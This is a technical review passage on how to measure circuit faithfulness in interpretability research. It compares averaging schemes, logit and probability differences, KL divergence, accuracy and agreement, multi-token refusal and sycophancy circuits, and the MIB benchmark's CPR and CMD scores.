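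The 87% that Wang and colleagues report for the IOI circuit is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller and colleagues compared this with dividing on each prompt first and then averaging, which gave substantially higher percentages. The ratio of means gives more weight to prompts where GPT-2 small has a stronger preference, so the circuit must recover a larger share of the logit difference where that preference is weaker.

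BABA prompts scored higher than ABBA prompts under both orders of averaging, so the overall score depends on the mix of prompts as well as on how they are averaged.

Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) as large as 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts. They argue that an ideal circuit should have low variance as well as a good mean. Otherwise, the search may have selected the circuit partly because its very high and very low scores balance out. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

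### Per-prompt averaging in current work

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much it matters whether scores are normalised before or after averaging, but some researchers still normalise first. Punzo and colleagues, for example, compute normalised faithfulness for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts and then take the mean. The denominator for each pair, which they call the margin, is the full model's result on the clean prompt minus its result on the corrupted one.

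The margins vary widely between prompt pairs. The margin in Gemma 3 4B is 5.2 for "The tree was planted by the" and "The tree was choked by the". The margin in Qwen 3 4B is 0.053 for "The program was reviewed by the" and "The program was encrypted by the". If the circuit's margin is off by 0.05, the score changes by about 1 percentage point on the first pair and 94 points on the second.

Two of their filters limit this problem. The first keeps only pairs on which the full model favours people after the clean prompt and things after the corrupted one, so the denominator is always positive. The second requires a margin above 0.5, but it applies only to the 500 pairs used to find each circuit and not to the thousands used to test it. Small margins are still rare in the test sets. Going by their counts, 21 of the 4,221 test pairs for GPT-2 have margins at or below 0.5, as do 46 of the 3,800 for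 Qwen. A score of 1,000% on one Qwen pair would raise the mean by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Only a score in the tens of thousands of percent, like those in the IOI results, would change the mean noticeably.

The score of 1.54 in Llama is still hard to interpret. The circuit could overshoot by about 50% on every pair, or it could be nearly right on most pairs and far off on a few with tiny margins. A ratio of means would help distinguish these cases, because pairs with tiny margins have almost no weight in it.

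Averaging is a bigger problem for circuits that explain a single prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025) finds a separate circuit for each question in a dataset, scores it on that question and averages the scores. It reports that normalised faithfulness is unreliable on general datasets such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The instability makes it hard to judge a circuit, or even to tell whether adding edges improves it, so the paper proposes a different measure.

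### Are the extreme scores only small denominators?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the variation between prompts is mostly harmless. They think the worst scores come from dividing by a number close to 0 and are weak evidence of whether the circuit is missing something important.

They define the full model's behaviour on a pair of prompts, $Q_G$, as its result on the clean prompt minus its result on the corrupted one. $Q_{G'}$ is the same quantity for the circuit. Their faithfulness score $\Phi$ is the ratio of the two, which is the same as normalised faithfulness, and they measure how far it is from 1:

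$$\Phi = \frac{Q_{G'}}{Q_G}, \qquad U = |1 - \Phi|, \qquad U' = |Q_{G'} - Q_G|$$

$U$ is the unfaithfulness, and 0 is the best value. $U'$ is the unnormalised gap between the circuit's result and the full model's. Since $U = U'/|Q_G|$, a prompt can have a high $U$ either because the circuit's result is far from the model's or because the model hardly responds to the change in the prompt.

Their main example is sample 78, a sentence of the form "The keys from the cabinets". The model has to predict a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt has a singular subject. In GPT-2 small, most sentences of this form had low unfaithfulness scores with circuits of about 826 edges, but sample 78 scored about 20. Each sentence had its own circuit, so averaging edge scores over sentences that need different circuits didn't cause the high score.

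The score for sample 78 also changed erratically with circuit size, rising from 0.267 with 31 edges to about 80 as the circuit grew. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the full model on one prompt by coincidence. Adding edges may bring the circuit closer to the model over the whole range of prompts but further from it on that prompt.

To reduce this noise, they define a pessimistic version of the score. If $U(m)$ is the unfaithfulness of a circuit with $m$ edges, the pessimistic unfaithfulness is the worst value at that size or any larger one:

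$$\bar U(m) = \max_{\hat m \ge m} U(\hat m)$$

A chance match at 31 edges then no longer counts as a success if the match disappears later. Researchers can only estimate this maximum from the circuit sizes they tested.

A rough bound supports the paper's explanation of sample 78. The metric for subject–verb agreement is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones. It lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between circuit and model can't exceed 2. For the unfaithfulness to reach 80, $|Q_G|$ must be at most 2/80, or 0.025, which means the full model barely distinguished the two prompts.

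Wu and colleagues then tested whether this explains bad scores in general. Across sentences of the same form, as $|Q_G|$ rose, the pessimistic unfaithfulness tended to fall and the pessimistic unnormalised gap tended to rise. So the sentences with the worst scores usually had small absolute errors. They found the same trends for agreement, IOI and choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and over a range of circuit sizes.

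Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, which Wu and colleagues expect once a circuit is faithful on nearly every sentence. For the task of choosing a later year, the unnormalised gap rose with $|Q_G|$ and then fell, and they removed the top 30% of the range of $|Q_G|$ before computing the correlation. That correlation is therefore evidence only about the lower 70% of the range, although the extreme scores occur there.

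### Selective contribution scaling

A small denominator would produce bad scores even if the circuit's errors were random. Wu and colleagues also propose that selective contribution scaling explains why the circuit recovers a smaller share of weak behaviour. By this they mean that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the contributions of its most important edges grow a lot, while those of the many minor edges hardly change.

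The two prompts from the averaging example can illustrate it. Suppose the circuit contains a few strong edges and leaves out many weak ones:

| | Strong edges (in the circuit) | Weak edges (left out) | Full model | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.6 | +0.4 | 4.0 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 500% |

The strong edges contribute about seven times as much to the logit difference on the first prompt as on the second. The weak edges raise or lower it by 0.4 on each prompt. A circuit that leaves out the weak edges is therefore off by 0.4 on both, which is a tenth of the full model's logit difference on the first prompt and four times the full model's logit difference on the second.

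To look for this pattern in real models, Wu and colleagues scored each edge with a variant of EAP-IG and ranked the edges by absolute score. They then calculated the average rank, weighted by score:

$$\mu = \sum_{\ell} u_\ell\, \ell$$

Here $u_\ell$ is the share of the total absolute score from the edge at rank $\ell$. A high $\mu$ means that a large part of the total comes from low-ranked edges. Sentences with a small $|Q_G|$ had a higher $\mu$. Their circuits therefore captured a smaller share of the total score, and circuits that captured a smaller share had higher unfaithfulness. These are correlations between quantities from the same edge scores, so they are consistent with the explanation but don't prove each step.

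Because of this pattern, Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for a whole set of prompts. It gives little weight to prompts on which the model barely responds. They also point out that search methods such as EAP-IG average their edge scores over prompts, so they in effect look for a circuit that explains the total behaviour. They still consider faithfulness useful for following how a circuit improves as it grows, but not for judging which of two prompts has the better circuit.

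### How much of the spread this explains

Small denominators almost certainly explain the outliers that Miller and colleagues found. On a prompt with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, the circuit would need a logit difference of 712 to score 20,000%. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01, the circuit needs only 2. Such prompts must be rare but are to be expected, since GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit on 0.7% of IOI prompts and its logit difference is presumably close to 0 on some others.

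The plain ratio is also a poor measure of how well the circuit performs the task when the full model prefers the wrong name. If the full model's logit difference is −0.2 and the circuit's is +0.6, the circuit scores −300% even though it gets the answer right. If both differences are negative, the score is positive even though both get the answer wrong.

The interquartile range is harder to dismiss because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so a few prompts with tiny denominators can't account for its width. On a prompt with an average logit difference, 50 percentage points correspond to 1.8 logits, enough to change the odds of "Mary" over "John" by a factor of about six. The difference between ABBA and BABA prompts also remains when one takes the ratio of means, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

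The two papers also differ in their circuits and ablations. Miller and colleagues scored one circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and replaced nodes with averages. Wu and colleagues scored circuits from an automatic search and replaced edges with activations from corrupted prompts. They fitted some circuits to a single sentence and derived others from edge scores averaged over sentences of the same form. Wu and colleagues' results show that even a good search can produce extreme scores, but they don't show that the hand-found circuit has no real gaps.

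Two examples from Wu and colleagues show that a low score can reflect a real shortfall. On a sentence about senators, the full model scored the right verb forms 0.353 higher than the wrong ones, and the circuit scored them 0.336 higher, keeping 95% of the difference. On a sentence about teachers, the figures were 0.120 and 0.072, so the circuit kept only 60%. The absolute gap was also about three times as large for the teachers sentence (0.048 against 0.016), so the lower percentage doesn't come only from dividing by a smaller number.

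Small denominators can also make a circuit look better than it is. In the Alignment Forum post on SAE errors, excluding prompts on which the full model's logit difference was small lowered the circuit's mean faithfulness by more than a third.

Errors on weak prompts may also matter. In the example with strong and weak edges, the edges outside the circuit reduce the second prompt's logit difference from 0.5 to 0.1. If they had reduced it by 0.6 instead, the full model would have chosen the other name. Someone studying how the model usually does the task can reasonably ignore such edges, but someone studying why it makes mistakes can't, because mistakes are most likely on prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

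### What to report

The first numbers to report are the raw average logit differences of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit. Readers can use them to calculate the gap and the plain ratio between the circuit and the full model, as well as the normalised score. They can also check whether the empty circuit, which sets the zero point of the normalised score, has no preference or prefers another answer.

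Both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios are worth reporting. A large gap between them, as in the two-prompt example, probably comes from prompts with small denominators. Even when the two agree, the circuit can have large errors on individual prompts, since scores of 50% and 150% on two prompts with equal denominators average to 100% either way.

The distribution over prompts shows how far the circuit's logit differences are from the full model's. A plot is best, but the median, interquartile range and worst cases fit on one line. When prompts fall into obvious types, such as ABBA and BABA, each type needs separate results.

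The unnormalised gap should be the average, over prompts, of the absolute difference between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. In the two-prompt example this gives 0.4, whereas subtracting the averages gives 0. Dividing 0.4 by the full model's average logit difference of 2.05 gives an error of about 20%. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in this figure, and it can't explode because the full model's logit difference is near zero on one prompt. A scatter plot of the circuit's logit difference against the full model's shows the gap on every prompt and needs no denominator.

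Researchers should report how they handled small and negative denominators. If they exclude prompts below a threshold, they should fix the threshold before scoring the circuit, and report the number of excluded prompts and the score with and without them. Excluding prompts also narrows the claim. Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the model gave the expected preference on both prompts, between 45% and 50% of the total, and they note that their circuits therefore don't explain the model's failures.

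## Other ways to compare outputs: probabilities, KL divergence and accuracy

The logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the full model and a circuit give these probabilities on the IOI prompt:

| | "Mary" | "John" | A third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Circuit | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

"Mary" is six times as probable as "John" in both rows. The logit difference is therefore ln 6, or about 1.79, for both, and the circuit recovers 100% of it. Yet the circuit would nearly always output the third token. Other measures pick up the change:

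| Measure | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Probability difference | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 1.27 nats |
| Top answer | "Mary" | the third token |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms.)

### Probability difference

The probability difference is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If $s$ is the total probability of the two names and $d$ is the logit difference, then

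$$p_{\text{Mary}} - p_{\text{John}} = s\cdot\frac{e^{d}-1}{e^{d}+1}$$

In the example, the fraction is 5/7 for both the full model and the circuit, while $s$ falls from 0.7 to 0.07. The probability difference therefore shrinks when both answers lose probability in the same proportion, while the logit difference stays the same.

However, the fraction flattens out as $d$ grows. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56. With $s$ fixed, a circuit that doubles this logit difference has a probability difference only 6% above the full model's, and a circuit that reduces it to 2, a loss of 44%, has a probability difference only 19% below. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's logit can therefore look almost perfect.

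Low probabilities can also hide a head's negative effect. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time in a corrupted run and measured the probability of the original answer. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", this probability averaged 0.03 in the corrupted run. No head could lower it by more than that, because a probability can't be negative. Restoring one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 drop they required for detection. They detected both heads with the logit difference. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at about 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability, but still detected both using the logit difference.

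Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability for this reason. However, they measured the probability of a single token, whereas a difference between two probabilities can fall as low as −1. Their argument applies to the probability difference mainly when both answers are improbable, as with unrelated names.

The measure also affected where in the prompt GPT-2 XL seemed to process a fact. On factual questions, they added up the effects of restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token and, separately, at its middle tokens. The last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

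### Tasks with many right answers

Probabilities are more useful when a prompt has many right answers. "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" has 58 of them, from 42 to 99. In subject–verb agreement, any verb that agrees with the subject is right. Hanna and colleagues use sums for both tasks. For this Greater-Than prompt, the score is

$$\sum_{y=42}^{99} p(y)\;-\;\sum_{y=00}^{41} p(y)$$

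Each sum of probabilities is the probability that the next token belongs to that set, whereas a sum of logits has no such meaning. Averaging the logits in each set, as Punzo and colleagues do, is safer, but Hanna and colleagues find it "not entirely satisfying". One drawback is that an average counts every token equally. Raising the logit of a very unlikely year by 2 barely affects what the model outputs, but it changes the average as much as raising the logit of the most likely year by 2. Another option is the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums of probabilities, which equals the logit difference when each set has one token.

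A sum also does not show how probability is spread within a set. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a circuit can get a high Greater-Than score by always answering 99. Such a circuit ignores the start year, yet its probability difference would be 1, higher than the 0.81 that Hanna and colleagues report for GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore add a version that compares only the ten years after the start year with the ten before it. For a start year of 1741, a circuit that always answers 99 scores 0 on this version.

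They also use Kendall's tau to compare how the circuit and the full model rank all 100 two-digit endings. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of endings and −1 if they disagree on every pair. One very small circuit, with 99.77% sparsity, scored 0.71, which means it ordered about 85% of the pairs as the full model did.

The probability difference has a different problem on subject–verb agreement. GPT-2 small's difference is only 0.16 on the clean prompts and −0.16 on the corrupted ones, presumably because many words other than the listed verbs can come next. A circuit could therefore raise its score by making all the listed verbs more probable, without getting better at distinguishing singular from plural verbs. The probability difference is still reasonable for tasks with sets of answers, but papers should also report the total probability of the two sets.

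### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the whole distribution. If $p_G(t)$ and $p_C(t)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token $t$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_G\|p_C)=\sum_t p_G(t)\,\ln\frac{p_G(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

In the opening example, the KL divergence is $0.6\ln 10 + 0.1\ln 10 + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.93) \approx 1.27$ with the full model first and 0.89 with the circuit first. Putting the full model first penalizes a circuit most for giving low probability to tokens that the full model gives high probability.

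Conmy and colleagues called KL divergence the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried. It avoids the overshoot that made the logit difference unstable in their searches, and it works for any next-token task because it doesn't require a specified right and wrong answer. They also measured how well ACDC recovered circuits found by hand, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the probability difference.

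KL divergence was not better for every method, as Head Importance Scoring did slightly better on IOI with the logit difference (0.84 against 0.79). KL divergence also didn't solve the problem of finding components that make the right answer less likely. ACDC never recovered these negative heads in IOI when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

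Because KL divergence covers every token, it also penalises changes that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the full model's remaining 0.3 is split between "the" and "her":

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "her" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Circuit that swaps "the" and "her" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Circuit with no preference between the names | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

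The circuit that swaps "the" and "her" matches the full model exactly on the two names, so its logit difference and probability difference are perfect. The circuit with no preference between the names has lost the behaviour, but its KL divergence is much lower than the first circuit's.

This also makes it hard to say what counts as a low value. Bhaskar and colleagues use 0.69 as a reference point for IOI. This is ln 2, the KL divergence if the full model gave the right name a probability of 1 and the circuit gave each of the two names a probability of 0.5. At 96.6% sparsity, with 200 examples for the search, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25, ACDC's 0.92 and EAP's 3.47. But GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability far below 1, and in the table above, losing the preference completely gives a KL divergence of only 0.20. A value of 0.25 therefore doesn't establish that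 a circuit can do IOI. Bhaskar and colleagues also report the logit difference, which addresses this directly.

One can restrict the comparison to relevant tokens. For Greater-Than, Bhaskar and colleagues compute all their measures over only the 100 two-digit endings. This removes the penalty for unrelated changes but, like the logit difference, misses shifts in probability between the chosen tokens and all the others. If one rescaled the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" to add up to 1, the circuit in the opening example would have a KL divergence of 0.

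KL divergence is suitable for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's full output on a set of prompts, and for tasks with no obvious wrong answer to compare against. A claim about one particular contrast also needs a measure of that contrast.

### Numerical problems with KL divergence

In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of 0, but a computer can round a tiny probability down to 0. If the circuit's probability is 0 where the full model's is not, the KL divergence is infinite. Wu and colleagues had this problem with Pythia-160M and left KL divergence out of their main results, although their experiments with it supported the same conclusions. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids taking the logarithm of a rounded zero.

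Rounding also affects very small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tests the scores that edges get when researchers ablate them one at a time in PyTorch. Most edges have so little effect that the rounding error can be as large as the score, and some scores come out negative. The errors are concentrated in scores below about $10^{-6}$, so they change which minor edges pass a threshold but hardly affect the ranking of the most important ones. The problem is worse in larger models because their scores are smaller. The median score was $3\times10^{-8}$ in GPT-2 medium, against $9\times10^{-7}$ in the smaller model. Whole circuits usually have divergences of tenths of a nat, so rounding is a problem when searching for a circuit rather than when computing its final score.

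A third difficulty arises when the model is almost certain of its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies written chains of reasoning rather than circuits, found that a KL-based score became unstable after reinforcement learning made the answers nearly deterministic. Large values then partly reflected how peaked the distributions were. The same could happen with circuits in heavily trained models. Checking whether the highest divergences come from the prompts on which the full model is most certain would help detect this.

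Some researchers calculate KL divergence over only the most probable tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, uses only the top 100 logits when it tests replacement models. The resulting score isn't comparable with one calculated over the whole vocabulary.

### Accuracy and agreement with the model's own answer

Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token ranks highest among the candidates, so it depends on which tokens are candidates. The circuit in the opening example is right if the only candidates are "Mary" and "John", but wrong if every token is a candidate. *Circuit Condensation* restricts the candidates to the right token and a fixed set of alternatives. It also reports KL divergence, because a circuit can be accurate without reproducing the model's output.

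Accuracy doesn't measure margins, so a circuit with a logit difference of 0.01 counts as right, just like one with 3.56. A circuit can also favour the right answer clearly on average and still have poor accuracy. Bhaskar and colleagues found a very small circuit, with 99.79% sparsity, for choosing "he" or "she" after a name. Its average logit difference was 0.97, which makes the right pronoun about 2.6 times as probable as the wrong one. But its top answer was right on only 55% of prompts and matched the full model's on 64%. These averages don't show whether, when the circuit was wrong, its top answer was often the wrong pronoun or some other word.

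Agreement, also called exact match or top-1 agreement, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model choose the same answer, right or wrong. A circuit that corrects some of the model's mistakes gains accuracy but loses agreement on those prompts. Agreement is therefore the better test of a claim that the circuit explains what the model does.

Zhang and colleagues split agreement into two parts. $A_{\text{ok}}$ is the agreement on prompts that the full model gets right, and $A_{\text{err}}$ is the agreement on those it gets wrong. If the model's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the overall agreement is

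$$A=(1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{ok}}+\varepsilon\,A_{\text{err}}$$

When errors are rare, $A_{\text{err}}$ has almost no influence on the total. For example, GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with the model 99.3% of the time while reproducing none of its mistakes.

Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits for CodeLlama-13B show how much this split can matter. The model has to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or True", after either an instruction or a few worked examples. The paper reports the first three columns below, and the last two follow from them if the model and the circuit always answer "True" or "False".

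| Prompt | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Agreement | $A_{\text{ok}}$ | $A_{\text{err}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% | 92% | 80% |
| Worked examples | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% | 94% | 69% |

With the instruction, the circuit's accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's, but their answers differ on 10% of prompts. The circuit gets about 6% of prompts wrong that the model gets right, and nearly 4% right that the model gets wrong, so the differences largely cancel out in the accuracy. With worked examples, overall agreement is slightly higher, but the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's mistakes. Random guessing would reproduce half of them, so reproducing 69% is not much evidence that the circuit explains them.

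Agreement also ignores margins. A prompt where the model's top two answers are nearly tied, so that a tiny change can flip the result, counts as much as one where the top answer is far ahead. Agreement is most informative alongside the logit difference on each prompt.

### Behaviours longer than one token

All these measures apply to a single next-token prediction. Refusing a request takes many tokens, and each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so small differences can build up. If its errors were independent, a circuit that picks the same token as the model 95% of the time would reproduce a 20-token response exactly only 36% of the time. But exact reproduction is too strict a standard, because the circuit can also refuse in different words.

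Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested circuits for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways. They measured the normalised faithfulness of the log-odds of refusing at a single position, the end of the prompt, before the model generates any text. They also used each circuit to generate responses to 64 harmful prompts and had a classifier label each response as a refusal or not.

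They compared two circuits of 10,699 edges each. The direct circuit came from a single search from input to output. The two-stage circuit combined the results of separate searches before and after layer 15.

| | One-position score | Refusals in free generation | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 98.44% | 100% |
| Two-stage circuit | 85.61% | 90.63% | 88.37% |
| Direct circuit | 71.10% | 51.56% | 30.23% |
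| Corrupted run | 0% | 31.25% | 0% |

The last column normalises the refusal rates in the same way as the one-position score. The two measures rank the circuits in the same order and give nearly the same score for the two-stage circuit. Their scores for the direct circuit are far apart, as it keeps 71% of the log-odds gap but only 30% of the gap in refusals. With 64 prompts, the direct circuit's refusal rate has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 64%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

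The raw log-odds, which elsewhere in the study average 4.94 for the full model and −12.64 for the corrupted run, may explain the discrepancy. If the same endpoints apply here, even odds of refusing correspond to a score of about 72%. The direct circuit's score of 71.10% then corresponds to a log-odds of about −0.1, or a 47% chance of refusing, which is close to its actual rate of 52%. The two-stage circuit's 85.61% corresponds to a log-odds of about 2.4, or a 92% chance, against an actual rate of 91%. The one-position measurement may therefore predict both refusal rates quite well, and the normalisation makes the direct circuit look better than it is. The prediction fails for the corrupted run, whose log-odds imply almost no refusals although it refused 31% of the time. Some responses may begin as if to comply and refuse later, which a score at the first position can't detect.

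A compromise is to score a fixed text. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stored a sycophantic answer and a normal answer to each question. They then measured how strongly the model prefers the sycophantic one:

$$M = \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\,\log p(a^{\text{syc}}_t) \;-\; \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\,\log p(a^{\text{norm}}_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ of an answer, and its probability depends on the instruction, the question and the answer's earlier tokens. Averaging over tokens keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The clean and corrupted runs use the same stored answer, so their positions can be lined up for resample ablation, which is difficult when each run generates its own text.

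On this measure, a circuit of 99,979 edges had a faithfulness of 76.8%. When the circuit generated text freely, a judge model gave its responses an average sycophancy score of 75.07, compared with 80.53 for the full model and 22.84 for the corrupted run. The circuit therefore kept about 91% of the gap between those two. The fixed-text score understated how well this circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, whereas the one-position score overstated it for the direct refusal circuit. A much smaller sycophancy circuit, with 9,776 edges, did poorly on both tests, with a faithfulness of 16.9% and an average sycophancy score of 27.38.

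Fixed-text scores are practical for finding circuits because search methods such as EAP-IG need a score with a gradient, which classifying sampled text doesn't provide. But these scores can't show what a circuit would write by itself, because the next token of the stored answer replaces the circuit's own output at every step. A claim that a circuit produces refusals or sycophantic answers therefore needs a test in which the circuit generates text freely, and the rate of those answers is compared with the rates for the full model and the corrupted run.

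## Scoring across circuit sizes and comparing discovery methods

A faithfulness of 90% is impressive for a circuit with 1% of the model's edges but nearly meaningless for one with 95%, since the full model scores 100% by definition. Most search methods rank the edges, so a researcher can use one search to score circuits of many sizes, such as the top 0.1% and the top 1% of edges. Plotting normalised faithfulness against circuit size gives a faithfulness curve, which starts at 0 for the empty circuit and ends at 1 for the full model. The curve may not rise steadily, because it can exceed 1 while the circuit lacks edges that lower the right answer's logit, then fall once those edges are added.

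### The smallest circuit above a threshold

The simplest way to compare two curves is to choose a level of faithfulness and see which method reaches it with fewer edges. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1 to 2% of the edges. Punzo and colleagues also used 85%, and *Sparse Transformer* used 95%. Nothing about a language model singles out any of these numbers, and changing the threshold can change the winner:

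| Circuit size | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 2% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 80%, method A needs 1% of the edges and method B needs 2%. At 85%, A needs 5% and B still needs 2%.

The same threshold is also easier to reach when the corrupted prompt has its own answer. If the full model's logit difference is 4, a circuit needs a logit difference of 3.4 to reach 85% when the corrupted run's is 0, but only 2.8 when it is −4. The smallest circuit above the threshold may also be one of the chance matches that Wu and colleagues describe, where slightly larger circuits fall below the threshold again.

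### CPR and CMD

The MIB benchmark avoids the threshold by scoring the whole curve. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges and $f$ is normalised faithfulness, Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. In practice they measure $f$ at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and join neighbouring points with straight lines. This is the trapezoidal rule:

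$$\text{CPR} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{9} (k_{i+1}-k_i)\,\frac{f(\mathcal{C}_{k_i})+f(\mathcal{C}_{k_{i+1}})}{2}$$

For CMD, $|1-f|$ takes the place of $f$.

The two metrics match the two purposes that researchers have for circuits. CPR measures how well a method finds the components that help with the task, and CMD measures how closely its circuits match the model, including the components that hurt performance. MIB also builds the circuits differently, taking the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the highest absolute scores for CMD. A method's CPR and CMD in MIB's results therefore usually describe different series of circuits.

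Many published CPR values exceed 1, which is possible only if some circuits score higher than the full model. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, for example, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20. The full model's point contributes 0.25 of that, so the smaller circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of about 3.9. Measured from the corrupted run, they favour the right name on average almost four times as strongly as the full model does.

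### Counting the size of a circuit

Comparing curves requires a common measure of size, and circuits can consist of edges, whole nodes or single neurons. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If the circuit keeps only some of the numbers in a node's output vector, each outgoing edge counts in proportion:

$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u\cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

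$N_u$ is the set of numbers, here called neurons, in the output of node $u$, and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of neurons that the circuit keeps. Dividing by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a share of the model.

A whole node therefore adds many edges to a circuit's size. In GPT-2 small, the token vectors feed the query, key and value of all 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers and the logits. That is 445 edges, or 1.4% of the model's total. A circuit of whole nodes must include the token vectors to receive any input, so it can't work at the four smallest sizes on the grid. One of the 768 numbers in each token vector counts as only 0.58 of an edge, so the benchmark's node-level baselines select single neurons. They still do much worse than edge-level methods, because each neuron adds a share of every edge leaving its node.

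Other papers also report a CPR but measure circuit size differently. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines size in its node-level tests as a percentage of the number of nodes. It counts 157 nodes in GPT-2 small, so a 1% circuit has one node and the three smallest sizes round down to zero. A node-level CPR computed this way isn't comparable with an edge-level one.

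### How much each size counts

The grid has as many points below 5% as from 5% upwards, but the small sizes hardly affect the score. The trapezoidal rule amounts to giving each size a fixed weight. These weights follow from the grid, though Mueller and colleagues don't list them:

| Circuit size | Weight in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.0075 |
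| 2% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

The five smallest sizes have a combined weight of 0.034. The circuit with half the model's edges, which nobody would try to interpret, has a weight of 0.4. Four invented curves make the consequences easier to see (this arithmetic doesn't come from the MIB paper either):

| Faithfulness curve | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
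| 0 up to 50% of edges, 1 at the full model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 up to 2% of edges, 1 from 5% on | 0.97 | 0.034 |
| 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 at every size below the full model | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The first curve is what a method that finds nothing would produce. Its CMD is about 0.75, with 0.499 coming from circuit sizes between 0.1% and 50% and 0.25 from the straight line from 0 to 1 over the last half. Mueller and colleagues got the same result on IOI in GPT-2 small by giving every edge a random score between −1 and 1 and building circuits from those scores. Averaged over three seeds, these circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. So a method needs a CMD below 0.75, not just below 1, and a CPR above 0.25 to do better than a random ranking.

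Across the other models and tasks, random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. A CMD of 0.68 would result if a random half of the edges recovered about 17% of the behaviour and smaller circuits recovered none. Most models evidently can't do these tasks when a random half of their edges is missing, so doing better than random is a weak test of a discovery method.

The second curve is more worrying because a method whose circuits fail completely at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% still gets a CMD of 0.034, close to the 0.03 that EAP and EAP-IG both score on IOI in GPT-2 small. A low CMD is therefore almost no evidence about circuits of the size that Hanna and colleagues looked for. A gap of 0.01 between two good methods also means little, since it could come from the half-model circuit having a faithfulness of 0.975 in one case and 1 in the other.

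### Overshoot and negative components

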